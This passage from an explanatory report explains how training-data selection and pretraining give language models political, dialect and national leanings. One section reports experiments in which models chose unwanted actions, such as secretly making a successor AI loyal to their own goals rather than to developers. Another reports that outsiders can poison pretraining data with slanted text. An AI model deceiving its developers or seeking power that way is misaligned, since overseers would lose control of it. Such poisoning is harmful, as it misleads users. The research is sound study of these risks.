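Subject mattered much more. An opinion piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than one about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered a piece's score by about 5 points.

The filter did not select for accuracy, which might have justified these preferences. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference between the filter's scores for reliable and unreliable news outlets. On 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, the question the candidate had answered predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' mark did. The filter also ranked Pulitzer-winning plays and poetry below fan fiction.

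Lucy and colleagues found that filters also favoured some occupations over others. When they simulated removing the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, their copy of GPT-3's filter removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 23% of estate agents'. When they simulated keeping only the top 10%, it kept 38% of news correspondents' pages. The favoured occupations varied with the reference set, with a filter trained on Wikipedia alone favouring sopranos, conductors and composers, and one trained on pages linked from Reddit favouring game developers and data scientists.

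Quality filters seem to select mainly by subject and genre, and a group loses most when its members write about subjects that the reference set covers poorly. Some results suggest that the filters don't simply favour the powerful. They kept individuals' pages more often than organisations' pages, and the size of a country's economy had no significant relationship with its scores. People in less prestigious jobs did score lower, but only slightly.

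### African American Language

A writer's dialect can also make their work less likely to be included. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) searched 12 open corpora for African American Language (AAL), a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. AAL has its own grammar, in which "He be driving" means that he drives habitually. A classifier labelled between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents as AAL in most of the corpora, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages. Black Americans are roughly 14% of the US population. The AAL shares are far too low to be explained by the fact that some Black Americans don't speak it, or that the corpora include English from many countries.

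The classifier makes many mistakes. Three native speakers of AAL who had studied linguistics read 1,054 of the texts from C4. They found features of AAL in 45% of the texts with the lowest classifier confidence, but in only 23% of those with the highest. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The true share of AAL could therefore be even lower, although the classifier may also miss AAL in pages that are mostly in another variety.

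The readers judged that native speakers were unlikely to have written 51% of the AAL they found. Most of that looked machine-made, and some came from companies imitating AAL on social media, including an advertisement that told people to "ball out" by clicking a link. About 12% of the documents the classifier had labelled as AAL overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics. A model trained on this text would be exposed to AAL in performance and marketing far more than in ordinary conversation. The readers also rated about a quarter of the texts as reinforcing stereotypes, but they agreed with each other no more than would be expected by chance, so this figure is unreliable.

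C4's blocklist accounts for some of the shortage. The list removed about 8% of all documents, but 37% of those the classifier had labelled AAL. Deas and colleagues then tested 16 automated filters on web pages in AAL and in White Mainstream English, their term for the variety associated with white Americans and common on Wikipedia. Thirteen were more likely to remove the AAL pages. Length may explain part of the difference, because the AAL pages were about a third shorter on average and the school-newspaper study found that GPT-3's filter favours long documents.

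Most of the filters were more likely to keep transcripts of everyday AAL conversation than tweets or song lyrics. Such transcripts are rare online, so even a fairer filter would keep little ordinary speech. Deas and colleagues did not train models on these corpora, so their results cannot show how much the shortage contributes to the prejudice against dialect speakers that other researchers have found in models' answers.

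### How often each source counts

Developers also decide how many times to train the model on each source. According to OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times and the pages linked from Reddit almost three times, but through only 44% of the filtered Common Crawl text. A sentence in Wikipedia therefore counted nearly eight times as much as one in the filtered text.

These weights favour the people who write the chosen sources. Gururangan and colleagues cite research showing that Wikipedia's editors are disproportionately male and less likely to come from rural areas, and that 71% of Reddit's users in 2016 were men. In an open copy of the Reddit-linked corpus, 1% of websites supplied 75% of the documents, with the BBC and the *Guardian* at the top. Developers tend to repeat the sources they also use as models of quality, so the weights may further disadvantage writers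 already disadvantaged by the quality filter.

### Whether the losses are necessary

Developers have good reasons to filter. Much of the web is spam, boilerplate, pornography and abuse, and developers with limited computing power want to use it on more useful text. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) tested strict filtering for German, which has much less text than English. Models that trained several times on a small, strictly filtered set consistently beat models that trained once on a larger, less filtered one. Stranisci and colleagues cite research in which removing toxic text from the training data made models produce less of it, though the models then did worse on other tests.

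Mohri and colleagues found that the advantage of filtered text disappears with enough computing. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion weights on samples of Common Crawl and on filtered versions of those samples. On the smallest sample, small models did better with filtered text, but models with 330 million weights or more eventually did best with no filter. This held even though the researchers judged the models by how well they predicted cleaned-up text, which should have favoured the filters. Large models could also benefit from extra pages with the words in random order.

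This is not yet a practical alternative for developers. The researchers extrapolate that training on all of Common Crawl would start to beat filtering at about 10^30 operations, far more than any publicly known model has used. They also did not test whether their models produced more abuse.

Some of the losses come from inaccurate filters. A filter that took account of context could remove more abuse and less of everything else. In the tests by Stranisci and colleagues, all four filters missed 2,948 sentences that a newer safety model classed as toxic or unfair to some group, while flagging many that the two readers thought harmless. C4's blocklist deletes pages that discuss sex in a medical context but misses swear words spelled with asterisks.

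Developers could also set a separate threshold for each group. In the example of groups A and B, keeping the best 57% of each group's documents would still leave 570 documents and preserve B's 10% share. But this requires knowing who wrote each document, and the AAL classifier was wrong about more than half of the texts that the native speakers checked. Separate thresholds also cannot help people whose writing no crawler collected. To include these people, developers would have to find new sources and get permission to use them, and Lucy and colleagues point out that some writers would prefer to be left out.

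## How pretraining turns text into leanings

Pretraining turns the proportions in the developer's chosen corpus into probabilities. If most of the documents call a tax unfair, the model gives "unfair" a high probability in similar sentences. As a result, a view held by most writers can end up as the only one that users see.

### Why the best prediction matches the text

The training software scores each prediction by its loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token the writer used. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. The average loss over the corpus is the cross-entropy, and pretraining changes the model's weights to lower it.

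Suppose a corpus contains 100 sentences that begin "The new property tax is", of which 70 continue with "unfair" and 30 with "fair". If the model gives "unfair" the probability *p* and "fair" the rest, its average loss is

−0.7 × ln *p* − 0.3 × ln(1 − *p*)

A prediction of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.693, and 0.7 gives 0.611. A prediction of 0.9 raises the loss to 0.765, because the loss on the 30 "fair" sentences rises by more than the loss on the other 70 falls. A prediction of 1 makes the loss infinite. The loss is lowest where its slope, −0.7/*p* + 0.3/(1 − *p*), is zero, which happens only at *p* = 0.7.

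Aboulalaâ (2026) explains in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that the same holds for any number of possible words. Cross-entropy is the sum of the text's entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The entropy measures how unpredictable the writers are, and no model can reduce it. The divergence is a penalty that is zero when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text and positive otherwise. In the tax example, the entropy is 0.611, and a prediction of 0.9 adds a penalty of 0.154.

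The logarithmic loss rewards a model for representing the minority view in proportion to how many writers hold it. If the software only counted correct guesses, a model could do no better than to guess "unfair" every time, and it would gain nothing from learning that 30 writers disagreed.

However, this is a proportion of text, not of people or evidence. A lobby group that publishes forty different articles counts forty times. If writers were evenly split on the tax, but a quality filter kept 70% of the critics' pages and 30% of the supporters', the best prediction would still be 0.7. In Aboulalaâ's account, a high probability means that a sentence is typical, not that it is correct.

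Real corpora rarely contain the same opening a hundred times, and most questions that users ask don't appear in them at all. A model can still make predictions because it represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, and passages that tend to continue in similar ways have similar lists. What it learns from articles about fuel duty therefore affects its predictions about property tax. This is why a model can have a leaning rather than just a store of memorised sentences. The 0.7 is idealised, because the model blends evidence from many passages that are only roughly alike.

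The prediction also depends on who seems to be writing. A good model might give "unfair" a probability of 0.95 after the first lines of a taxpayers' association newsletter, but 0.2 after those of a housing charity's leaflet. A base model makes a different prediction for each kind of document rather than holding a single opinion of the tax. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which proposes teaching models their assistant role from the start of pretraining, describes the usual assistant as a blend of whichever voices in the corpus come closest to that role. This blend matters a great deal when a user gives no clues about their own politics, because the model falls back on it.

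### How a majority becomes the only view

A model that has learned the 70–30 split perfectly can still produce one-sided text, because the software has to choose a single word from the probabilities. Greedy decoding always chooses the most likely one. If a hundred users ask about the tax, they all get "unfair", and the 30 writers who disagreed have no influence on the output. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, reports that greedy decoding is still widely used and is a common option in the interfaces that companies offer to programmers, although it tends to produce repetitive text.

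Chat assistants usually draw words at random instead, but their software often adjusts the probabilities first. A setting called temperature, *T*, raises every probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 1, nothing changes. At 0.5, "unfair" rises from 70% to 84%, and at 0.2 it reaches almost 99%.

Another common method, top-*p* sampling, keeps the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to some threshold, typically between 0.9 and 0.95, and discards the rest. This is meant to remove the thousands of unlikely words that would make a sentence incoherent, but it can also remove rare opinions. If 65 of 100 writers had called the tax "unfair", 30 "fair" and 5 "theft", a threshold of 0.9 would remove "theft".

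These methods favour the most likely wording, which may not express the majority's view. Suppose the 70 critics split between "unfair" (28), "unjust" (22) and "wrong" (20), while all 30 supporters write "fair". Greedy decoding outputs "fair" every time, so the model expresses only the minority's view. Most opinions take more than one word to express, so such mismatches can arise at many points or cancel out. Anyone measuring a model's leaning therefore needs to know the decoding settings, because greedy decoding can produce the same view every time even when the model gives substantial probability to others.

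### Political text and political answers

If pretraining works as the arithmetic suggests, a model's political stances should follow those in its corpus. The best-known evidence for this comes from Ceron and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.88 between the two. They chose three model families whose corpora barely overlap. Olmo 3 was trained on Dolma 3 and then, in midtraining, on Dolmino 3. Falcon2 was trained on RefinedWeb, a web corpus, and the older Pythia on the Pile, a collection of web pages, books, papers and other sources.

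Nobody could classify every document, so they drew random samples of roughly 145,000 to 474,000 documents per dataset, leaving out collections of code and mathematics. The table shows how lopsided each dataset was:

| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
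| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT examples | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
| Preference pairs | Olmo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

The post-training data contain less political material than the pretraining data, but that material is more lopsided. In every dataset, well over 90% of the documents had no clear political slant.

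A count of left and right is too crude to compare with a model's answers, partly because the two sides often write about different things. Minority rights and affordable housing were prominent topics in the left-leaning documents, and taxation, Christianity and gun laws in the right-leaning ones. Ceron and colleagues therefore also had a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, judge whether documents supported or opposed eight kinds of policy. For each policy, the corpus gets the score

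stance = (*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*)

where *S* is the number of supporting documents and *O* the number of opposing ones. The score runs from −1, when every document with a position is opposed, to 1, when all are in favour. In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives 622/1,056, or 0.59. Restrictions on migration had 234 supporters and 280 opponents, for a score of −0.09. Neutral documents do not count, so the score cannot distinguish a subject that fills the corpus from one that a few hundred pages mention.

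The models responded to 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries, such as a proposal for free childcare on at least three days a week. The researchers wrote each statement in six forms, including one negated and one with the meaning reversed, and paired each form with twelve instructions. They collected 30 answers to every combination at a temperature of 1, or 2,160 answers per statement. The reversed statements expose a model that agrees with everything, and sampling at a temperature of 1 avoids the exaggeration that greedy decoding can cause.

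Most of the models favoured a larger welfare state, environmental protection, minority rights and international cooperation, and opposed deregulation and limits on migration. The corpora leaned the same way. Both the corpora and most of the models had only weak stances on law and order.

The average of 0.88 is less solid than it sounds because it covers only seven pairings of a model with a dataset, and five of them involve versions of Olmo 3. The other two models, Falcon2 and Pythia, reached 0.88 and 0.66. Pythia's plausible range runs from −0.09 to 0.93, so its result is compatible with no relationship. Ceron and colleagues attribute this to Pythia's many unusable answers, which is believable for an old base model. Still, Pythia's answers slightly favoured restricting migration, while the text in its corpus leaned slightly against it.

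Each correlation is calculated from only eight policies, so misjudging one or two can also change the result considerably. Two people who labelled 200 documents agreed well on environmental protection (0.89 out of 1) but much less on budget cuts and debt (0.48). The automatic labels, which came from GPT-5.4 mini, were least precise on law and order. If that model tends to label ambiguous documents in the direction that language models generally lean, the corpora will seem to match the models more closely than they do.

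To check the left–right imbalance without a classifier, the researchers counted documents from 94 American news outlets. Between 80% and 86% came from outlets that lean left. However, 74 of the 94 outlets lean left, so a corpus that drew equally on all of them would already get 79% of its documents from left-leaning outlets. The check confirms the direction of the imbalance but gives little evidence of its size.

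The most serious difficulty is the similarity of the corpora. Their stances on the eight policies correlate at 0.96 on average, and at 0.997 for RefinedWeb and the Pile. Falcon2's answers must therefore match the Pile, which it was not trained on, about as well as they match its own training text. The study cannot show that each model follows its particular corpus, because no corpus in it leans in a clearly different direction.

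Correlation also ignores scale, so a model that doubled or halved every leaning in its corpus would still correlate with it perfectly. The 0.88 correlation shows that models tend to favour the same policies as their text and to be most one-sided on the same ones. It is no evidence for the tax example's prediction that models reproduce the proportions in their text.

### Changing the text on purpose

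Researchers can get around these problems by changing the text themselves. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) did this early on with two small models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They further trained copies of each model on one of six collections: left-wing, centrist or right-wing text from either news sites or Reddit. They removed posts that a classifier flagged as hateful, to study the effect of ordinary partisan writing.

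The researchers then gave the copies the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on a social and an economic scale, each from −10 to 10. (How reliable such questionnaires are for language models is a separate problem.) Left-wing text generally moved the models left and right-wing text moved them right. The researchers single out RoBERTa's shift from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale after training on left-wing Reddit posts. Most changes were small, and training RoBERTa on more text, or on the same text more times, did not push it towards the ends of the scale.

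Feng and colleagues also found effects outside politics. They trained copies of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, all on the same examples. On hate speech against Black people, the copy pretrained on right-wing Reddit scored 88.0 and the copy pretrained on left-wing news scored 89.9. On hate speech against white people, the right-wing Reddit copy scored 86.9 and the left-wing Reddit copy 85.1. These gaps are only about two points, but users of a platform moderated by one of these models would have had no reason to suspect that it had been pretrained on politically slanted text.

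This experiment, like the later one with Wikipedia and Grokipedia, started from models that had already finished pretraining, so what they had learned before could weaken the effect of the new text. Tice and colleagues' experiment on AI behaviour avoided this problem by starting from random weights. Web text contains a lot about machines that deceive or rebel, from *2001: A Space Odyssey* to technical papers on AI safety. The researchers suspected that a model trained to predict such text will also predict bad behaviour when it plays the part of an AI.

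The researchers trained four models, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The first got the ordinary corpus. For the second, they removed documents that mentioned AI companies, famous fictional machines or general AI terms, along with any that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills". They replaced the removed documents, which made up 9.3% of the pretraining text, with repeats of others. The third was also trained on synthetic documents about well-behaved AI, and the fourth on a similar amount, roughly 1% of its text, about AI systems that misbehave.

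The test used 2,671 scenarios drawn from articles, blog posts and podcasts about AI safety. In one, an AI has to design its successor and can make that successor loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of unwanted choices from 45% to 9%. Removing AI-related text cut it only to 31%, and adding documents about misbehaving AI raised it to 51%.

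The fall to 9% is the strongest of these results, particularly since it carried over to scenarios that the documents did not cover. The effect of filtering also carried over, with a drop from 40% to 22% on those scenarios. The rise to 51% did not carry over, since both models scored 40% on those scenarios. It is also hard to interpret, because each question has two options and random guessing would score 50%. Extra models trained on the synthetic documents only near the end of training give better evidence that bad examples do harm, because they chose the unwanted action far more often than chance.

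All the models then went through the same SFT and preference optimisation, modelled on Olmo 3's. The table gives the rate of unwanted choices before and after, with no instructions except how to answer:

| Text about AI in the corpus | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 35% |
| Removed | 31% | 31% |
| Misbehaving AI, added throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Misbehaving AI, added only at the end | 74% | 46% |
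| Well-behaved AI, added throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Well-behaved AI, added only at the end | 1% | 15% |

Post-training narrowed the differences but did not remove them. The model with good examples throughout still made the unwanted choice about a third as often as the model trained on the ordinary corpus. It made that choice slightly more often after post-training than before, perhaps because the safety examples in post-training dealt mainly with users' harmful requests and rarely with AI systems seeking power.

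### Results that do not fit

The model with bad examples throughout ended up better than the one with no added examples, at 27% compared with 35%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training. This would be useful if it held up, but the same documents had the opposite effect when they came at the end, and the explanation does not account for why timing should matter so much.

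The effect of timing is also evidence against the idea that a model simply learns the proportions in its corpus. The models given the documents only at the end were trained on about 500 million tokens of them, less than a tenth of what the others received, yet their base versions changed more. One likely reason is that the synthetic documents made up half of the text in that last stretch. Training goes through the text in order, and each weight update can partly undo earlier ones, so a base model's probabilities probably reflect text from late in training more than a count over the whole corpus would suggest.

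The researchers also tried adding fiction with admirable machines, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. It had much less effect than documents that described an AI's choice in a dangerous situation and the reasons for it. The stories may have spent too many words on plot and scenery, or a small model may not be able to generalize from a kind robot in a story to a decision about sabotage. The main documents may also have worked so well because they resembled the test. The researchers had generated them from the test's own scenarios, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question.

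Other tests suggest the effect was narrow. The added documents barely changed the models' scores on the five personality traits psychologists most often measure, such as extraversion. Good examples also did not protect a model against later corruption. After further training on subtly harmful medical, financial or sports advice, all four main models began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

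Larger models have given weaker results. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers trained three copies of a model similar to o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, using 230,000 of the same synthetic documents. One copy read about well-behaved AI, another about misbehaving AI and a third about neither. All three then learned to reason through mathematics and coding problems. On the original questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. In tests of realistic conversations, the first two scored about the same on most measures, and both did at least as well as the third. When the copies worked as agents, the average differences were not significant.

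OpenAI's researchers say they cannot explain why bad examples sometimes led to better behaviour. Perhaps any text about AI safety makes the subject more prominent, which gives later training more to build on. Their test was not a full replication, because they added the documents after pretraining and used only about 340 million tokens. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about applying the 9% figure to the assistants people use.

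The size of a model is probably not the whole explanation. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested models of up to 110 billion weights on an invented task, choosing which ship to send on a trading run. Some copies first read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others read about dispatchers who maximise profit. All then trained on examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the first group followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time. The difference came from the documents, but replacing just 2% of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut the rate of following the charter to 13%.

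### From AI behaviour to politics

The experiments show that training text can cause a leaning, but not that the political leanings in Ceron and colleagues' study arose that way, because none of the experiments trained models from scratch on corpora that differed only in political balance. Feng and colleagues used partisan text but started with finished models, as did the experiment that added articles from state-controlled media.

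There are good reasons to expect the same cause. The loss is computed the same way for a sentence about pensions as for one about robots. Political documents also make up about 6% of Dolma 3, several times the 1% that made such a difference to Tice and colleagues' models. Olmo 3's base model already leaned in the same direction as the later versions, so post-training cannot be the only source, although midtraining had included some instruction examples.

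The size of the effect is much harder to guess. The synthetic documents described the tested situations directly and all pointed in the same direction. Ordinary political writing is more like the fiction that failed. A column about a closed library may imply a view of public spending without stating it, and the next document may imply the opposite. A model might absorb less per token from such text. It might also absorb more than the stance scores indicate, since documents that the classifier labeled neutral can still present one side's assumptions as common sense.

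A direct test would be easy to design. Researchers could train one model on all of Dolma 3 and another on a version with equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents, then put the 239 statements to both. Balancing the corpus would mean removing left-leaning documents that make up about 1.7% of it. At the $1.75 an hour that Tice and colleagues assume for each chip, two runs on the scale of theirs would cost about $70,000. Several runs on each corpus would be worth the money, because with only one model per corpus, a small political difference could not be distinguished from ordinary variation between training runs.

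## How a state-controlled press reaches foreign chatbots

The corpora that Ceron and colleagues compared all lean the same way, so their study could not show that a model reflects the leaning of its own training text. Text in different languages offers a sharper contrast. The Chinese government directs and censors much of what people in China can publish about their leaders, and American companies train their models partly on Chinese web pages. If models absorb leanings from text, the same assistant should describe China's government more favorably in Chinese than in English.

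*AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, gives an example. When researchers asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, it answered that China is not generally considered one, but when they asked in Chinese, it answered that this depends on the definition of democracy.

One pair of answers could be a fluke, but six studies in *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) together suggest that such differences are systematic and that state control of the press causes them through the models' training data. Most of the evidence is indirect because outsiders cannot inspect the data used to train ChatGPT or Claude.

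### State phrasing on ordinary web pages

The researchers started with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One contains about 423,000 articles that Chinese newspapers appear to have printed from central government scripts. The other contains about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They searched for five-word sequences from these articles in the 189 million Chinese documents of CulturaX, an open corpus built from Common Crawl.

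About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, overlapped substantially with one of the collections. Among documents that named particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3.3% to 24%, depending on the name. The share for pages about football and the weather was close to the average. Two assistants read a sample of pairs that barely counted as matches. One judged that in 86% of the pairs, the documents were copied from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% were.

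The researchers also say that matching documents are 41 times as common as pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia. But they identified the matching documents by wording and the Wikipedia pages by web address, which leaves out Wikipedia text copied to other sites. When they searched for Wikipedia's wording the same way, the ratio fell to about 12, which is a fairer figure and still large.

Only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded all of those sites would leave most of this text in the corpus. The websites with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a publisher of online fiction. Most of the pages shared only some passages or stock phrases with official articles and were otherwise different, so removing duplicate documents would not help much either.

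State media has several advantages over independent media in getting into training data. State-owned outlets do not depend on subscriptions, so their articles are often free to read and crawlers can collect them, while independent publishers increasingly use paywalls or refuse AI crawlers. State authorities also give many newspapers the same script at once, and other websites then copy the wording. Censorship removes pages that would contradict the state's account.

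A match shows only shared wording, so a page that quotes a slogan to criticise it would also count. CulturaX is also only one corpus, and the companies behind commercial models could have filtered this material out. To test whether they had, the researchers in the second study picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguish state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web text, such as formulas about following Xi Jinping Thought. They gave the first ten words of each phrase to five models from OpenAI and Anthropic and checked whether the models produced something close to the rest.

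The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. These rates were at least as high as the rates for common phrases from other Chinese web pages, such as copyright notices and disclaimers. Rates like these are not low, because models can reproduce only a small part of their training text.

Memorisation is a better explanation than guessing for how a model completes state phrases, even though official language is formulaic. The researchers counted how each opening continued in CulturaX. Only 6.5% of the state openings always had the same ending, compared with 44% of the ordinary ones, so the state endings were harder to guess. However, memorising a slogan does not necessarily make a model favour the government that wrote it.

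### Training a model on scripted news

The third study tested whether state text changes a model's answers. The researchers took Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese, and trained copies of it further on one of three collections:

- newspaper articles that the state had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
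- ordinary Chinese pages from CulturaX, matched by length, with anything resembling state-coordinated media removed

The researchers then gave every copy the same short post-training in English, so that it could answer questions, and asked it in Chinese 144 questions about China. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a copy that had only had the post-training, and judged which was more favourable to China's government. If the extra text made no difference, each copy would give the more favourable answer about half the time. The copy trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave it in almost 80% of comparisons.

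Unscripted state-controlled news also made answers more favourable, but by less than the scripted articles did, and ordinary web pages made them only slightly more favourable than before, the smallest effect of the three. The scripted and unscripted news covered similar topics in the same years, so subject matter alone does not explain the scripted articles' larger effect. However, the topics were matched only loosely, using categories as broad as "local politics".

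The answers to "Is China an autocracy?" after 64,000 documents follow the same order:

| Further training | Answer, in summary |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government |
| Ordinary web pages | Yes, with a government led by the Communist Party |
| Other state-controlled news | No, it is a unitary socialist state with a hybrid system |
| State-scripted news | No, it is a democracy |

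Results on other questions were less clear-cut. When asked whether local elections in China are fair, the original model answered that they are "to a certain extent". The copy trained on ordinary web pages answered without this qualification and described the electoral system as multi-party. The copy trained on unscripted state news also answered that the elections are fair, but listed several problems with them.

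The experiment shows that scripted news can give a model a leaning, and the researchers got similar results with the newer Llama 3.1 8B. But the experiment probably exaggerates how much the same news affects a commercial model. The copies were trained on the articles at the end of pretraining, when text tends to have more influence, as Tice and colleagues also found. Llama 2's earlier training had also included so little Chinese that there was hardly anything to compete with the new articles. Post-training matters too, since the effect of the scripted news shrank when the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese. The 80% figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much.

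### Why the language of the question matters

Training on scripted news changed the copies' answers most when the researchers asked questions in simplified Chinese, the language of the articles. The change was progressively smaller in traditional Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which also share progressively fewer tokens with simplified Chinese. Answers in English also became somewhat more favourable.

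A model's predictions depend on who seems to be writing, and a question in Chinese looks like the start of a Chinese document. Since Chinese and English share few tokens, what a model learns from Chinese articles affects its Chinese predictions most.

The researchers used this to test commercial models from the outside. If a company's model answers the same question differently in two languages, the company's identity and the model's weights cannot explain the difference, since they are the same in both cases.

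In the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 questions such as whether Xi Jinping is a good leader, once in Chinese and once in English. They translated each pair of answers into a single language so that nine human raters could not tell which was which. On 70 questions about China, the raters judged the answer originally written in Chinese more favourable 75.3% of the time. On 191 questions about other countries, they did so 52.8% of the time, close to chance, though the Chinese answers were clearly more favourable on some of these 191 questions and clearly less favourable on others.

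The researchers extended the test to 828 questions about six countries, using GPT-4o and Claude Opus as judges. On questions about China, the judges rated the Chinese-language answer as more favorable 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for the more capable GPT-4o. For Anthropic's models, the figures were 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The difference evidently persisted in more capable models. Several models also gave more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese. China is friendly with both countries, so this fits the idea that training on Chinese media shaped the answers. Correcting the judges' verdicts with human labels barely changed the results.

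Users may ask about politics differently from researchers. The fifth study therefore used 822 messages that people had sent to ChatGPT in Chinese and 130 questions from Chinese question-and-answer websites, all mentioning Xi or the Communist Party. The answers were again more favourable to Xi and the party in Chinese than in English.

Users rarely ask such questions. The researchers estimate that about 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in their dataset began with a message about Chinese politics. In a sample of 98 of these, 47% of the users wanted ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay, and only 30% wanted an answer to a question. The leaning may therefore reach more people through essays and work documents than through direct questions about Xi. The dataset comes from people who let researchers keep their conversations in return for free access to ChatGPT, so it may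 not represent all Chinese speakers.

### Thirty-seven other countries

China could be a special case, so the sixth study looked at 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of its national language's speakers. A government that controls the press in such a country can affect much of what is written in that language. Spanish was unsuitable because newspapers in Mexico, Argentina and Spain all publish in it. The researchers asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries' governments, institutions and leaders, in English and in the national language. They then compared the answers with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index, compiled by the campaign group Reporters Without Borders.

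The less free a country's press, the more often the models gave a more favourable answer in the national language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, the Claude models showed almost no difference between the languages, while the GPT models tended to be more critical in the national language. The overall pattern remained when the researchers used other measures of media freedom. It also largely held when they replaced English with Spanish or Chinese, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese.

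This is a correlation across 37 countries, only six of which are in the index's worst category. Countries with little press freedom often differ from Norway or Denmark in other ways, such as wealth and how much people write online. Turkmen, for example, has far fewer web pages than Italian. In a small language, any source that publishes a great deal could dominate a model's answers, whether or not it belongs to a government. In a smaller test on vaccination schedules, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health agencies have a similar influence.

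### Is it the state or the language?

The most important rival explanation is that people writing in Chinese view China more favourably than people writing in English do, even without government direction. They may be patriotic, or know of achievements that foreign newspapers ignore. A model trained on their honest opinions would also give more favourable answers about China in Chinese.

The third study partly supports this. Ordinary web pages made Llama 2 more favourable to the government even after the researchers removed everything that resembled state-coordinated news. So some of the difference between languages in commercial models probably comes from Chinese writing in general. Scripted news had a larger effect per document, but it is a much smaller part of the Chinese web. Nobody knows how much of the total effect comes from each.

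The comparison across countries suggests that ordinary patriotism is not the whole explanation. Answers in Norwegian do not favour Norway's government, and answers in Danish do not favour Denmark's, although both should if people everywhere wrote more warmly about their own government than foreigners do. The same evidence makes it less likely that assistants guess users' nationality from their language and flatter them, since an assistant that did this would presumably flatter Danes as well.

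To test whether models are simply more positive about everything in some languages, the researchers asked about the United States and China in the languages of the 37 countries. The link with press freedom mostly disappeared, although answers in the languages of less free countries were somewhat more favorable to China.

People in countries without a free press may also sincerely approve of their governments more. This is hard to separate from state influence, because governments control the press partly to produce approval. Even the "ordinary" pages in the third study reflect state influence, since censors had already removed some of the criticism that might have appeared beside them. Training another copy of Llama on Taiwanese newspapers, which are published in Chinese without Beijing's censorship, would help. If that copy's answers became just as favourable to China's government, the language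 would be the more likely cause.

State control of the press very probably contributes to the difference between languages, but its share is unknown. No single study establishes the whole path from newspaper to chatbot. The first two studies show that state phrasing reaches corpora and commercial models, and the third shows that such text can change a model's answers. The last three show that commercial models behave as we would expect if such text had changed their answers.

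The six studies used models that are now obsolete, because the paper spent almost a year and a half in review, so the researchers repeated the tests of commercial models on newer ones. They report the same link with press freedom for GPT-5.5 across 38 countries in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article on the political science website Good Authority. They also added models from DeepSeek and xAI, and say their findings hold.

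### Influence by accident and by design

Governments can also affect models directly, by regulating the companies that make them. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, answered questions about China more favourably than GPT-4o 99% of the time, in both English and Chinese. Users can at least take DeepSeek's origin into account, but someone in Hanoi who asks an American chatbot about Vietnam's government has less reason to suspect that official media influenced the reply.

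The influence on American models looks like a side effect of propaganda meant for people. In UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*, Margaret Roberts, one of the researchers, says the results are not evidence that AI companies tried to please these governments, or that the governments had chatbots in mind. But now that so many people get information from chatbots, governments and companies have a reason to publish text aimed at training data.

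Governments that try to slant foreign chatbots by planting text in their training data might succeed. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that outsiders with no access to a developer's systems could plausibly get slanted text into pretraining data, and that small amounts of it shifted the preferences of small models. Post-training weakened the effect, especially in the larger of those models.

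### Refusals to criticise

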